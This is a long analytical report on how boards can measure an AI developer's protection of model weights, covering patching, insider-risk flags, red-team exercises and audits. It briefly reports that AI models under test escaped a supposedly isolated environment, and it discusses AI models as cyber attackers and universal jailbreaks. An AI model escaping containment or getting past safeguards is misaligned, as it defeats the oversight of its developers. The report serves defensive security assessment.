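| CISA's deadline for the most urgent flaws, from December 2026 | 3 days |
| Disclosure to first attack, BeyondTrust flaw, 2026 | 4 days or less |
| Median time to close a KEV flaw, one machine at a time, Abbasi | 9 days |
| Median time to a full fix of a KEV flaw, Verizon's 2026 edition | 43 days |

The interval in the BeyondTrust case is a sensible planning assumption for tools that manage privileged access, because they may well have a route to the weights. The case is a single example of a fast attack, though, so it does not establish the typical interval.

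### What AI-assisted discovery changed in 2026

Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Microsoft used to publish about 100 security advisories a month. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), an account of research by Cisco's Talos unit. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws.

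This surge makes old backlog figures almost impossible to compare with new ones. In a steady state, the number of open flaws equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. A developer that receives 100 flaws a month and fixes each in 15 days on average has about 50 open at any time. If arrivals double and the team works just as fast, its board would see the backlog double to about 100, even though flaws stay open no longer than before. Half-life would stay the same, which is a good reason to prefer it to backlog size. Days of exposure would double, which is appropriate if the new flaws are real and close to the weights.

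Exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure, though estimates of its growth vary. Talos counted 37% more additions to KEV than a year earlier, and 105% more published flaws. Google's monthly averages imply that exploitation rose by about 70%, while *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the rise at almost 100%. Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were known to have been exploited by the end of August. That share will probably rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit the most recent flaws.

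AI-found flaws seem to be more dangerous on average. Half of those Google identified let an attacker run code remotely, against 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers often point their agents at infrastructure and privilege boundaries. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 1% of AI-discovered flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That is about four times Google's overall exploitation rate, but the two companies use different data, and both counts leave out AI discoveries that nobody labelled as such.

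The evidence that AI has given defenders less time to respond is weaker than the evidence that it has increased their workload. Google suggests that attackers may be using language models to turn patches and published research into working attacks, which would explain the growth in attacks after disclosure. Verizon's 43-day figure predates the surge, so it doesn't reflect its effect. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI tools have worked through old code. Until then, the bottleneck is the capacity to fix vulnerabilities. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that some programmes that accept bug reports, including that of the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, have shut down because of the load.

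### Flaws that never enter the backlog

A zero-day never appears in a backlog, because a scanner can only look for flaws that someone has reported. A developer could have no open flaws, a half-life of one day and no overdue KEV entries when an attacker uses an unknown flaw against it. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, models under test got out of a supposedly isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages, according to IT Pro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. Google recorded 22 zero-days in August 2026, twice that year's monthly average. In May it had reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build one, although their mistakes probably spoiled the attack, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). States have used zero-days for much longer, and a developer's patching record is a poor guide to how well it would withstand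 such attacks.

Patching also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. After attackers exploited two zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler network devices in September 2026, Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before patching. For machines with a route to the weights, the developer can track the share of late or zero-day patches that were followed by a search of the logs for earlier entry. If a flaw was open for 30 days and attackers were using it for the last 20, the search has to cover at least those 20 days, and a machine whose logs do not go back that far should count as unchecked.

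## Insider-risk flags and their false alarms

Patching does not stop a thief who has a valid login and a legitimate reason to use it. Companies look for such people with insider flags, alerts that an employee's or contractor's behaviour may indicate theft, sabotage or coercion. Software can produce many flags, so they are easy to report to a board. But very few employees steal, so almost all flags concern honest people, and the number of flags is a poor guide to the risk of theft.

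### What insider programmes measure

Most programmes watch for some version of the signals below, each of which has common innocent explanations.

| Signal | What the company can record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual downloads | Someone copies far more than they or their teammates normally do | A move to a new project |
| Access outside a person's role | Someone opens files or enters rooms that their job does not require | Helping another team |
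| Activity near resignation | Copying in the weeks around someone's notice | Collecting payslips and personal files |
| Undisclosed foreign ties | A second job, company or government grant abroad that someone did not declare | A forgotten form, or a family business |
| Failed policy checks | Uploads to personal cloud storage, deleted logs, a login from one city and a door badge in another | Carelessness, or a network that misreports locations |

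Colleagues' reports are another source of flags, particularly when an outsider is trying to recruit an employee. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground.

Behaviour-scoring software combines the signals into one score per person. It estimates what is normal for each employee and for people in similar jobs. Suppose an engineer copies 2 gigabytes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1 gigabyte. If she copies 6 gigabytes one day, that is four standard deviations above her average, and the software might add 40 points to her score. Opening a storage system that nobody else on her team uses adds 20 points, and giving notice adds 30. If the threshold is 80, her total of 90 triggers an alert. Points often expire after a few weeks, so a thief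 who works slowly may never reach the threshold.

Points like these are somewhat arbitrary. A more principled method gives each signal a likelihood ratio, the share of thieves who show it divided by the share of honest staff who do. Multiplying the prior odds that someone is a thief by these ratios gives the new odds. If 2 employees in 4,000 are thieves, the prior odds are 1 to 1,999. Two signals with ratios of 20 and 5 raise them to 100 to 1,999, a probability of about 4.8%. The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent among thieves and among honest staff, and they often aren't. An honest engineer may copy more files, work odd hours and open old projects just because they are about to leave, and the software would count this as three separate pieces of evidence.

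### Why most flags are wrong

Take a developer with 4,000 staff, two of them malicious, and software that in a year flags 80% of malicious people and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. On average it flags 1.6 malicious people (2 × 0.8) and about 80 honest ones (3,998 × 0.02), so about 2% of its alerts are right. In general, if *b* is the share of people who are malicious, *d* the share of them that the software catches, and *f* the share of honest people it wrongly flags, then

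share of alerts that are right = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A vendor could truthfully call this software 98% accurate because it classifies 98% of employees correctly, but software that never flagged anybody would be 99.95% accurate.

| People monitored | Malicious | Honest people wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 staff | 2 | 2% | 1.6 | 80 | 2% |
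| 4,000 staff | 2 | 0.1% | 1.6 | 4 | 29% |
| 100 with weight access | 1 | 2% | 0.8 | 2 | 29% |
| 100 with weight access | 1 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 20 and restricting the software to people with weight access give nearly the same improvement, but the second assumes that one of the 100 people with access is malicious, which is 20 times the rate in the whole company. If thieves were no more common among people with access than among other staff, the group would contain 0.05 thieves on average, and still only 2% of alerts would be correct. There is good reason to expect a higher rate in this group, since people recruiting insiders target those who can reach the weights. Even without a higher rate, the security team would have two false alerts to investigate instead of 80, and could look at each properly.

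Stefan Axelsson described this problem for computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a system produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from attacks. Even a detector that catches all 20 can wrongly flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms are to be right. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

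The period a false-alarm rate covers matters as much as the rate itself. If the software wrongly flags a random 2% of honest staff each month instead of each year, it will flag about 860 of the 3,998 at least once in a year. A board given a false-alarm rate should ask whether it applies per person, per day or per event.

A flag that is right 2% of the time can still be useful because it raises the probability that someone is a thief from 0.05% to 2%. That justifies spending an hour on the person's logs, but not an accusation. If a second, independent check also caught 80% of thieves and wrongly flagged 2% of honest people, 44% of the people flagged by both checks would be thieves. However, requiring both flags would catch only 64% of thieves.

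All of these results depend on *b*, and nobody knows how many malicious employees a frontier developer has. If it has none, every alert is false, no matter how good the software is.

### Three cases at AI developers

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who worked on software for the data centres where Google trains large models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he copied text from internal files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that runs thousands of chips as one machine, but the charges did not involve model weights.

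Google noticed only when Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Around 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of them made about 19 months earlier.

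A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). By October he was appealing.

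xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. This account comes from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), and no court had tested its allegations when xAI filed it. On 25 July, Li received the last of about $7 million from selling shares. The same day, according to xAI, he renamed and compressed confidential files about its Grok models, copied them from his work laptop to personal storage, and deleted logs. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and on 1 August he signed a certificate that he had returned everything. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August in a routine review of logs from its security software. It says Li admitted the theft in writing, with his lawyer present.

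xAI also sued OpenAI, and there it alleged that Li had taken Grok's entire source code, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a law firm's summary. A judge dismissed that suit for the second time in June 2026, without leave to amend. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explained, she found that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle what Li had copied.

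In the most recent case, OpenAI staff found a recording device in the USB port of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors later said they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September on his computer, and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox. Investigators had dated the device's installation to 28 September, so either that date is wrong or he made the earlier recordings some other way. OpenAI said it had no indication that he took weights, source code or customer data.

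Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one charge of eavesdropping. His lawyers deny that he was stealing trade secrets for his native Saudi Arabia, and on 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

### Signals the companies had

In all three cases the company's own systems held evidence before anyone acted on it.

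| Case | Signal on record | What the company did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding | Uploads to a personal account, 2022–23 | Kept the network records, but found the uploads only in late December 2023 |
| Ding | Upload on 2 December 2023 | Questioned him within six days, accepted his signed statement |
| Ding | Roles at two Chinese start-ups | He did not disclose them; Google learned of one from his investor pitch |
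| Li | Upload on 25 July | Security software logged it; staff found it 17 days later |
| Li | Resignation on 28 July | Let him leave without further investigation |
| Alfozan | Nearly a dozen visits near a room he had no authority to enter | Apparently examined the camera footage only after finding the device |
| Alfozan | Questions to an internal tool about meeting rooms and calendars | Apparently the same |

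The details about Alfozan come from the FBI's complaint, as reported in the Associated Press's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). A software engineer who asks about meeting room capacity is usually booking a meeting, so a rule that flagged such questions would have produced many false alarms.

The clearest failure was in December 2023, when Google had a true alert. The investigator asked Ding about the upload that had triggered it, but the company searched his older records only after learning about his start-up from another source. Google also had a rule that compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their door badges. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his US office. That would have made Ding look present to anyone who checked attendance, and the rule could have caught the mismatch only if he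 had also logged in from a Chinese address.

Li's case is simpler because a log recorded the copying, but nobody read it in time. If his resignation had triggered a review that day, xAI would have found the upload two weeks earlier, while he was still an employee.

### What research on insider cases adds

CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insider cases since the early 2000s and has the largest research collection of them. *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak, 2012) summarises this work. People who stole intellectual property mostly used access their employer had given them, and many took material they had worked on themselves. Much of the copying happened within about a month of resignation. CERT's 2005 study of 49 sabotage cases, done with the US Secret Service, found that most of the saboteurs had previously behaved in ways that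 worried people at work, often after a dispute or dismissal.

The guide distinguishes an employee who takes their own work to a new job from one who plans over a longer period and often brings in others. Li, as xAI describes him, resembles the first type. Ding is closer to the second, since he finished his main series of uploads almost eight months before he resigned. A review of the 30 days before his notice would have found the December upload but missed nearly everything else.

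These findings describe people who were caught, and the studies had no comparison group of honest employees, so warning signs look more useful than they are. Suppose 80% of saboteurs and 20% of honest staff have an open grievance. In a company of 4,000 with two saboteurs, flagging everyone with a grievance would catch 1.6 saboteurs on average and about 800 honest people, so only about 0.2% of alerts would identify a saboteur. The cases also come from many industries and mostly predate frontier AI. A spy who intends to stay, or an employee under blackmail, may be happy at work and never resign.

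The finding about resignation carries over best to AI developers, because a developer knows who has given notice and can act on that without having to predict anything. If 10% of a developer's 4,000 staff leave in a year, it has 400 departures to review, or about eight a week. It would do far fewer full reviews if it limited them to people who could access the weights.

### Indicators a board can use

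A raw count of flags depends mainly on the threshold for flagging someone. If the security team raises the threshold so that the software wrongly flags 0.1% of honest people instead of 2%, the yearly count in the earlier example falls from about 82 to about 6, although the same two malicious people still work there. Better monitoring can also raise the count without any change in risk. Three other measures are more informative if the developer defines them carefully.

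Time to review is the time between the event that caused a flag and a person's decision on it. If the clock starts only when an analyst opens the case, the figure omits any weeks the record sat unread in a log. For weight transfers, review time is part of detection time, so the limit on it is the time needed to copy the weights. A delay like xAI's 17 days could be long enough to lose a whole model. The board should see the share of flags reviewed within the limit and the age of the oldest unreviewed flag. A review should count as complete only once someone has searched all available logs for the flagged person.

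The share confirmed is the number of flags that investigators confirm, divided by the number they review. A very low share means investigators are spending their time on honest people and may begin to dismiss alerts without reading them. A share near 100% is also a warning, because the threshold may be so high that only obvious cases reach it. The definition of a confirmed flag must separate theft from carelessness, or a team can raise the share by confirming that people used the wrong file-sharing service.

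Neither measure shows how many thieves the software misses. A lab can estimate this with planted tests like those for detection time, in which a few trusted employees imitate theft without the reviewers' knowledge.

"Permissions removed on departure" measures the share of leavers who lost all access to sensitive systems by the end of their last day, including access through shared keys and any program credentials they knew. With 400 departures, a 98% success rate leaves eight former employees with working access, so the board needs the number of people as well as the percentage. For anyone who could reach the weights, the acceptable number is zero. This indicator would have shown no problem in Li's case, because he allegedly copied the files a week before he left, so the board should also see the share of leavers whose logs someone reviewed before their last day.

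### Costs to staff

In the base-rate example, about 80 honest people a year come under suspicion. An investigation can damage a career even if it finds nothing, particularly when a manager hears about it. Security teams reply that employees never learn of most reviews, because an analyst checks the flag against a calendar or a project record and closes it. That protects reputations, but employees can't correct a mistake in a file they don't know about. A developer can limit the harm by hiding names from the analyst until the evidence meets a set standard, forbidding penalties based on a score alone, and deleting closed cases after a fixed time.

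Nationality is a weak signal of insider risk, even though the public cases involve foreign nationals. According to Mint, the leading companies employ many foreign nationals, China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, and several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability. Supporters of closer scrutiny can argue that foreign governments may have more ways to put pressure on people with family abroad. But suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 staff are foreign nationals and, in the most favourable case for this approach, both malicious employees are among them. Then 99.8% of the foreign nationals are honest, and the 2% software applied only to them would still be wrong in about 93% of its alerts. If one of the two malicious employees is a US citizen, the software would never screen that person.

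A handful of prosecutions also can't show how common theft is in any group, since investigators may look harder at some groups than others. The judge in Ding's case upheld the convictions for taking the files and rejected the ones that depended on a link to the Chinese government. Asking every employee to declare outside jobs, companies and foreign funding covers the conduct that mattered in that case. Rules that treat people differently because of national origin can also break US employment law and may drive away researchers a developer needs.

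Monitoring can also deter people from raising safety concerns. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three wrote that their dismissals had chilled open discussion of safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

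OpenAI replied that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also said that the company forgives good-faith mistakes and does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. In 2024 it also fired two researchers who had worked on safety, over alleged leaks, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. The pattern could reflect retaliation, or it could arise because safety staff deal more often with outside organisations and so have more chances to break the rules on sharing information.

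Whoever is right, the overlap is a problem for scoring software. An employee collecting evidence of a safety failure may read files outside their role, copy documents and contact outsiders, all of which also look like theft. A rule with no exceptions will flag whistleblowers, but exempting anyone who claims a safety motive gives thieves an excuse, and Ding did offer an innocent reason for his uploads. A workable arrangement combines a written list of what staff may share with named evaluators, a reporting channel that the scoring software does not monitor, and a review of any proposed dismissal by someone outside the security team and the employee's management.

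A developer can also check its flags for both kinds of bias. Suppose foreign nationals make up 25% of staff but 60% of the people flagged, and reviewers confirm their flags less often than other people's. The software is then probably flagging people for their nationality, or for something closely tied to it, such as travel or calls abroad. The developer can make the same comparison for employees who have raised a safety concern in the past year. Confirmed cases will be few, so it may take several years of reviews before a difference in confirmation rates means much, but a large gap in who gets flagged will show up much sooner.

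## Red-team results as a measure of resistance to theft

Access counts, patch speeds and insider flags each describe one part of a developer's defences. A red-team exercise, an authorised simulated attack, tests the parts together. The testers try to steal something, and the defenders, who do not know about the test, try to stop them. Short of a real theft, an exercise gives a developer the most direct evidence of how well its defences resist theft. But exercises are slow and expensive, so a developer will have only a few results, which are weaker evidence than they seem.

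### An exercise aimed at the weights

No general standard exists for simulating the strongest state attackers against AI companies, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The agenda ranks writing such a standard second for cost-effectiveness. The closest template is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs simulated attacks on the EU's most important financial firms. A simulated attack aimed at stealing model weights can follow the same steps.

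The developer first asks the red team to get a usable copy of a particular file out of the company. The file should be a decoy, stored next to the real weights under the same permissions, because taking the real weights would create another copy that could be stolen. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes exercises against tampering with models, recommends replica systems for a similar reason but acknowledges that they sacrifice some realism. A decoy in the live storage system keeps the exercise more realistic than a replica would.

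A red-team result depends heavily on where the testers start. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers starting outside the company get into its network in 20% of attempts and reach the weights in half of those. Then only 10% of attempts from outside succeed, and in a single exercise the testers will probably fail to reach the weights. If they start with an ordinary employee's login, half of their attempts succeed. Starting inside better measures the protection around the weights, while starting outside also tests the perimeter, so a board should see the two results separately.

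A small control team inside the firm manages the red-team exercise without telling the defenders, because people who expect an attack watch more carefully. A written plan lists the techniques the testers may and may not use. Under the EU rules, an outside intelligence provider also studies who might attack the firm, and the firm picks at least three scenarios.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers try to break in, move through the network and take the data out. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to the next system. If the defenders notice them, the control team can arrange for the test to continue in secret.

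In the debrief, the testers submit a report within four weeks of the attack. Within ten weeks, the defenders write their own report, listing the testers' steps they detected and the log entries that support each claim, and both sides replay the attack together. The firm must then produce a plan that names the root cause of each weakness and who will fix it.

The European Commission's list of required contents for this plan does not include a retest, so a developer should add one. The testers should try both the original route and variants of it, because NVIDIA's first fix for its Container Toolkit left a variant of the attack open for months.

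### Scans, bounties and tests of refusals

Companies use similar terms for red-teaming, vulnerability scans and conventional penetration tests, but scans and penetration tests provide much less evidence about resistance to theft. A vulnerability scan compares the software on each machine with a list of known flaws. It cannot show whether an attacker could reach the weights by combining a minor flaw, a reused password and a careless administrator. A conventional penetration test uses human testers, but it often covers a single system and does not test whether defenders notice an attack on the whole company.

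A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Participants choose what to work on and usually stop when they have enough for a reward, so a month with few reports could mean that security is good or that the rewards are too low. Some bounties have nothing to do with theft, such as the one Anthropic announced in 2025 for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards.

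AI developers also use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model give dangerous answers. A model could refuse every such request while its weights sat on an unprotected server. A board that reads "external red-teaming completed" should therefore ask whether the testers tried to get dangerous answers from the model or to break into the company's systems.

### Five results worth tracking

Suppose testers start from one employee's login and try to copy a 2-terabyte decoy through a network that limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second. They can read the file by day 30 and start copying. On day 40 an analyst recognises the intrusion, and the team cuts the testers off the same day.

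| Result | How to count it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reached | A usable copy is outside the company before containment | No, the testers had copied 54% |
| Time to reach the objective | From the start of the exercise to the complete copy | Not reached; read access took 30 days |
| Share of steps detected | Steps that a person recognised at the time, out of all steps in the testers' report | 6 of 20, or 30% |
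| Time to first correct alert | From the start until someone recognises a real sign of the attack | 40 days |
| Share of findings fixed on retest | Weaknesses that new attempts cannot exploit, out of all weaknesses found | 9 of 10 |

The "no" in the first row depends on the size of the decoy. A copy stored at four bits per weight would have taken 4.6 days to transfer, so the testers would have had it by day 35, five days before anyone noticed. The decoy should therefore be the size of the smallest copy that would be dangerous.

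Leg-ups and secret continuations also change what the first two rows mean. If the control team handed over a login on day 20, the 30-day result is not comparable with last year's. If the defenders caught the testers on day 5 and the control team let the test go on, a copy of the weights made on day 60 does not mean that the defences failed. The developer should record the outcome up to the first leg-up or detection, and report anything later as a lesson for the security team.

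The share of steps detected is easy to distort because the testers decide what counts as a step. It also counts all detections equally, although only those made before the weights were copied out could have prevented the theft. A step that the defenders found in the logs only at the debrief should count as recorded, not detected.

Fixing 90% of the weaknesses a red team finds would not prevent theft if one of the rest was enough on its own to reach the weights. The board should see the fix rate together with a yes or no on whether any tested route to the weights is still open.

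### How little a clean result proves

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Exercises, all clean | Highest plausible success rate | Time needed at 12 weeks each, back to back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 12 weeks |
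| 5 | 45% | 60 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | About 7 years |
| 59 | 5% | About 14 years |

After five clean exercises, a developer cannot rule out that nearly half of comparable attacks would succeed. Even the 30-exercise bound is not reassuring for a company with many attackers, because the chance of a theft grows with the number of attempts. The developer will also have changed its systems many times over seven years, so the early results would describe an outdated network.

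The bounds are also optimistic because successive exercises by one team are not independent. A team that does not know how to attack a server's management controller will miss that route every time. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer has a weakness the team cannot find, a 20% chance that it has one the team would find in half of its exercises, and a 50% chance that it has neither. Five clean exercises reduce the chance of a weakness from 50% to 38%, and further exercises by the same team could never bring it below 37.5%. One clean exercise by a new team with a 50% chance of finding the hidden weakness would then reduce it to about 24%.

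UK regulators strongly encourage financial firms to change testers between exercises and will question firms that do not, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025).

A successful red-team attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If the team copies the decoy weights even once, that proves a route existed, whatever earlier tests found. A board can therefore treat "objective reached" as an alarm, but it should not treat "objective not reached" as a sign that the risk is low.

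### What testers leave out

Testers must obey the law and stop when their contract ends. They cannot threaten an employee's family or offer a real bribe, and few companies would let them tamper with chips on the way to a data centre. The EU rules require the plan to set ethical limits on deceiving staff. Under those rules, testers are expected to know how to break into buildings, so a test can include physical entry, though a company can exclude it. Anthropic's list of attack routes includes coercing employees and breaking into offices to plant surveillance devices, and no ordinary exercise could test coercion realistically.

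Red teams also have limited time and staff. A twelve-week test lasts 84 days, while the median espionage intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undiscovered for 122 days. The minimum outside team under the EU rules is a manager and two testers, which gives 36 person-weeks over the test. RAND's OC3 attacker has ten professionals for several months, or about 130 person-weeks if "several" means three. Its OC4 attacker has 100 specialists for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, about 144 times the EU minimum for banks. The testers are also unlikely to have a stock of zero-days, which a state can save for valuable targets.

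A clean result from a minimum-sized team is evidence about attackers below OC3, although leg-ups (help given to the testers) partly make up for the team's limited time. When a developer can't test an attack method directly, it can assume the method has worked and start the testers from there. For example, it can give them an engineer's login and badge to simulate a successful bribe, or control of one server to simulate a successful zero-day, and see how far they get. Such an exercise shows what would happen after the bribe or the zero-day worked, but not how likely either is to work.

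*AI Security Priorities* states that companies often give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to make anyone fix the problems they find, which creates a false sense of security. Every red-team result that goes to the board should come with a list of what the test excluded.

### AI models as the minimum attacker

The simulated attacker should also get stronger as cheap tools improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built to be attacked. One range simulates a 32-step network attack. How far a model gets is a rough measure of what someone with little skill could do by running it.

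The developer can make this a rule by requiring its red team either to match the best result of any model available to outsiders, on a comparable range, or to use that model in the exercise. The minimum rises when a better model becomes available. It does not fall, even if a model's maker withdraws it, because attackers who had access to the model have usually learned from it.

The minimum can rise abruptly because small gains in reliability on each step compound. If the steps are independent, a model that completes each one with 90% reliability finishes all 32 in about 3% of runs, while a model with 98% reliability finishes in 52%. These figures are only illustrative, since real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry them. A developer that revised its exercise every three years could miss a jump like this.

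Completing a cyber range is a minimum test of a model's ability to steal weights and doesn't predict success against a real target. A range must contain a route to the end, whereas a well-protected weight store may have no route that the model can find. Failed runs on a range also have almost no consequences for the attacker. A model that succeeds in 3% of runs has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 runs, but on a monitored network each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

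A developer's best unreleased model may be a stronger attacker than anything outsiders have. Using it in red-team exercises is reasonable, since OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026. Automated attacks are also easy to repeat 30 times, but runs of one model share the same blind spots, so 30 failed attacks would not justify the 9.5% bound.

### Bank tests and what supervisors publish

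Bank supervisors have more experience with realistic attack tests than anyone in AI. The three most important regimes differ mainly in legal force. In the UK, the Bank of England and two other regulators run CBEST tests on the live systems of key financial institutions. The European Central Bank published the TIBER-EU framework in 2018, but following it is not legally required. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and requires selected firms to undergo such tests at least every three years.

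The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that DORA sets out what a test must achieve and TIBER-EU describes how to do it. Supervisors take part throughout, and under DORA they can refuse to recognise a test that breaks the rules. The ECB also says that the tests are meant to help a bank learn, not only to check whether it meets the requirements. If a poor result led to a penalty, a bank would have a reason to choose weak testers or easy objectives. An AI developer that ties its security chief's bonus to good red-team results would create the same problem.

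The 2025 CBEST results show that exercises can expose basic failures in firms that regulators have supervised for years. In 13 assessments, testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. They exploited unpatched systems, passwords in spreadsheets, and weak separation between development and production networks. Some help desks barely checked who was calling before resetting a login. Some firms' monitoring was too poorly tuned to notice data leaving. The help-desk finding supports counting support staff in effective access, because testers do use that route.

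The same firms had rated their own ability to gather and use threat intelligence above their targets. The two findings do not contradict each other, because good intelligence does not guarantee good defence, but a firm's self-rating is plainly a poor substitute for a red-team attack.

The Bank of England does not say how many of the 13 tests reached their objectives or how long the defenders took to notice. Without those figures, a developer cannot compare its results with the banks' and can use the summary only as a list of weaknesses to check. The regulators also want firms to verify that fixes work in operation and reduce exposure, not just record that they were installed.

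DORA has a similar gap, because the attestation that a firm receives after a test doesn't have to include the results. It has to contain only the dates, the scope, the kind of testers and the documents that the supervisor examined. The results go into a confidential summary for the supervisor, which lists the objectives the testers reached, the steps the defenders detected and the help ("leg-ups") the testers needed. Two firms could hold identical attestations even if testers reached every objective at one and none at the other. An AI company's statement that it "completed" an exercise also leaves out how far the testers got.

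### What AI developers disclose

Little has been published about red-team exercises that target model weights. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, one of the more detailed accounts, describes simulated attacks to find overlooked weaknesses and regular work with outside penetration testers and red teams. The company's security standard calls for periodic, broad and independent testing by experts who are "industry-renowned and have been recognized in competitive challenges". The company planned to engage such experts more often.

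The account omits the number of exercises, where the testers started, whether they reached the weights, and how long detection took. The standard also excludes insiders with access to systems that process weights, as well as states that specifically target the company. An exercise designed only to check the standard would leave out both groups, so even a perfect result would provide little evidence of resistance to the attackers a frontier developer has most reason to fear.

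Outside scorecards can obscure whether a red team has tested a company's weight security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) rated companies on what they had disclosed. It credited Anthropic for internal and external red-teaming based on tests for misuse, biological risks and similar dangers, and for protecting weights based on controls such as two-person approval. A reader who saw both credits could easily conclude that a red team had tested the weight security, but neither score measured that.

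Other developers commit to less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some have promised to protect weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Developers have good reason to keep the details of red-team results private, as they do with exceptions to access controls, but publishing the number of exercises, their starting positions and the share of findings fixed would reveal far less.

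### Who assesses, and with what access

A developer that picks its testers, writes their rules and summarises their report controls the result at every stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of frontier developers, which would cover weight theft among other risks. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions.

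| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What it can establish about weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Queries to the model, selected documents, company statements | Obvious gaps in the documents, with most claims taken on trust |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Internal security documents, incident records, interviews across departments | Basic control failures, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled |
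| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Direct checks of all important security protocols, and most concealment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Several audit teams, unannounced inspections, physical tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, including attacks on the auditors' own monitoring tools |

A January 2026 proposal recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. It judged the two highest levels not yet feasible and called the costs very uncertain. Some of its co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, though the proposal would also put those organisations under an oversight body.

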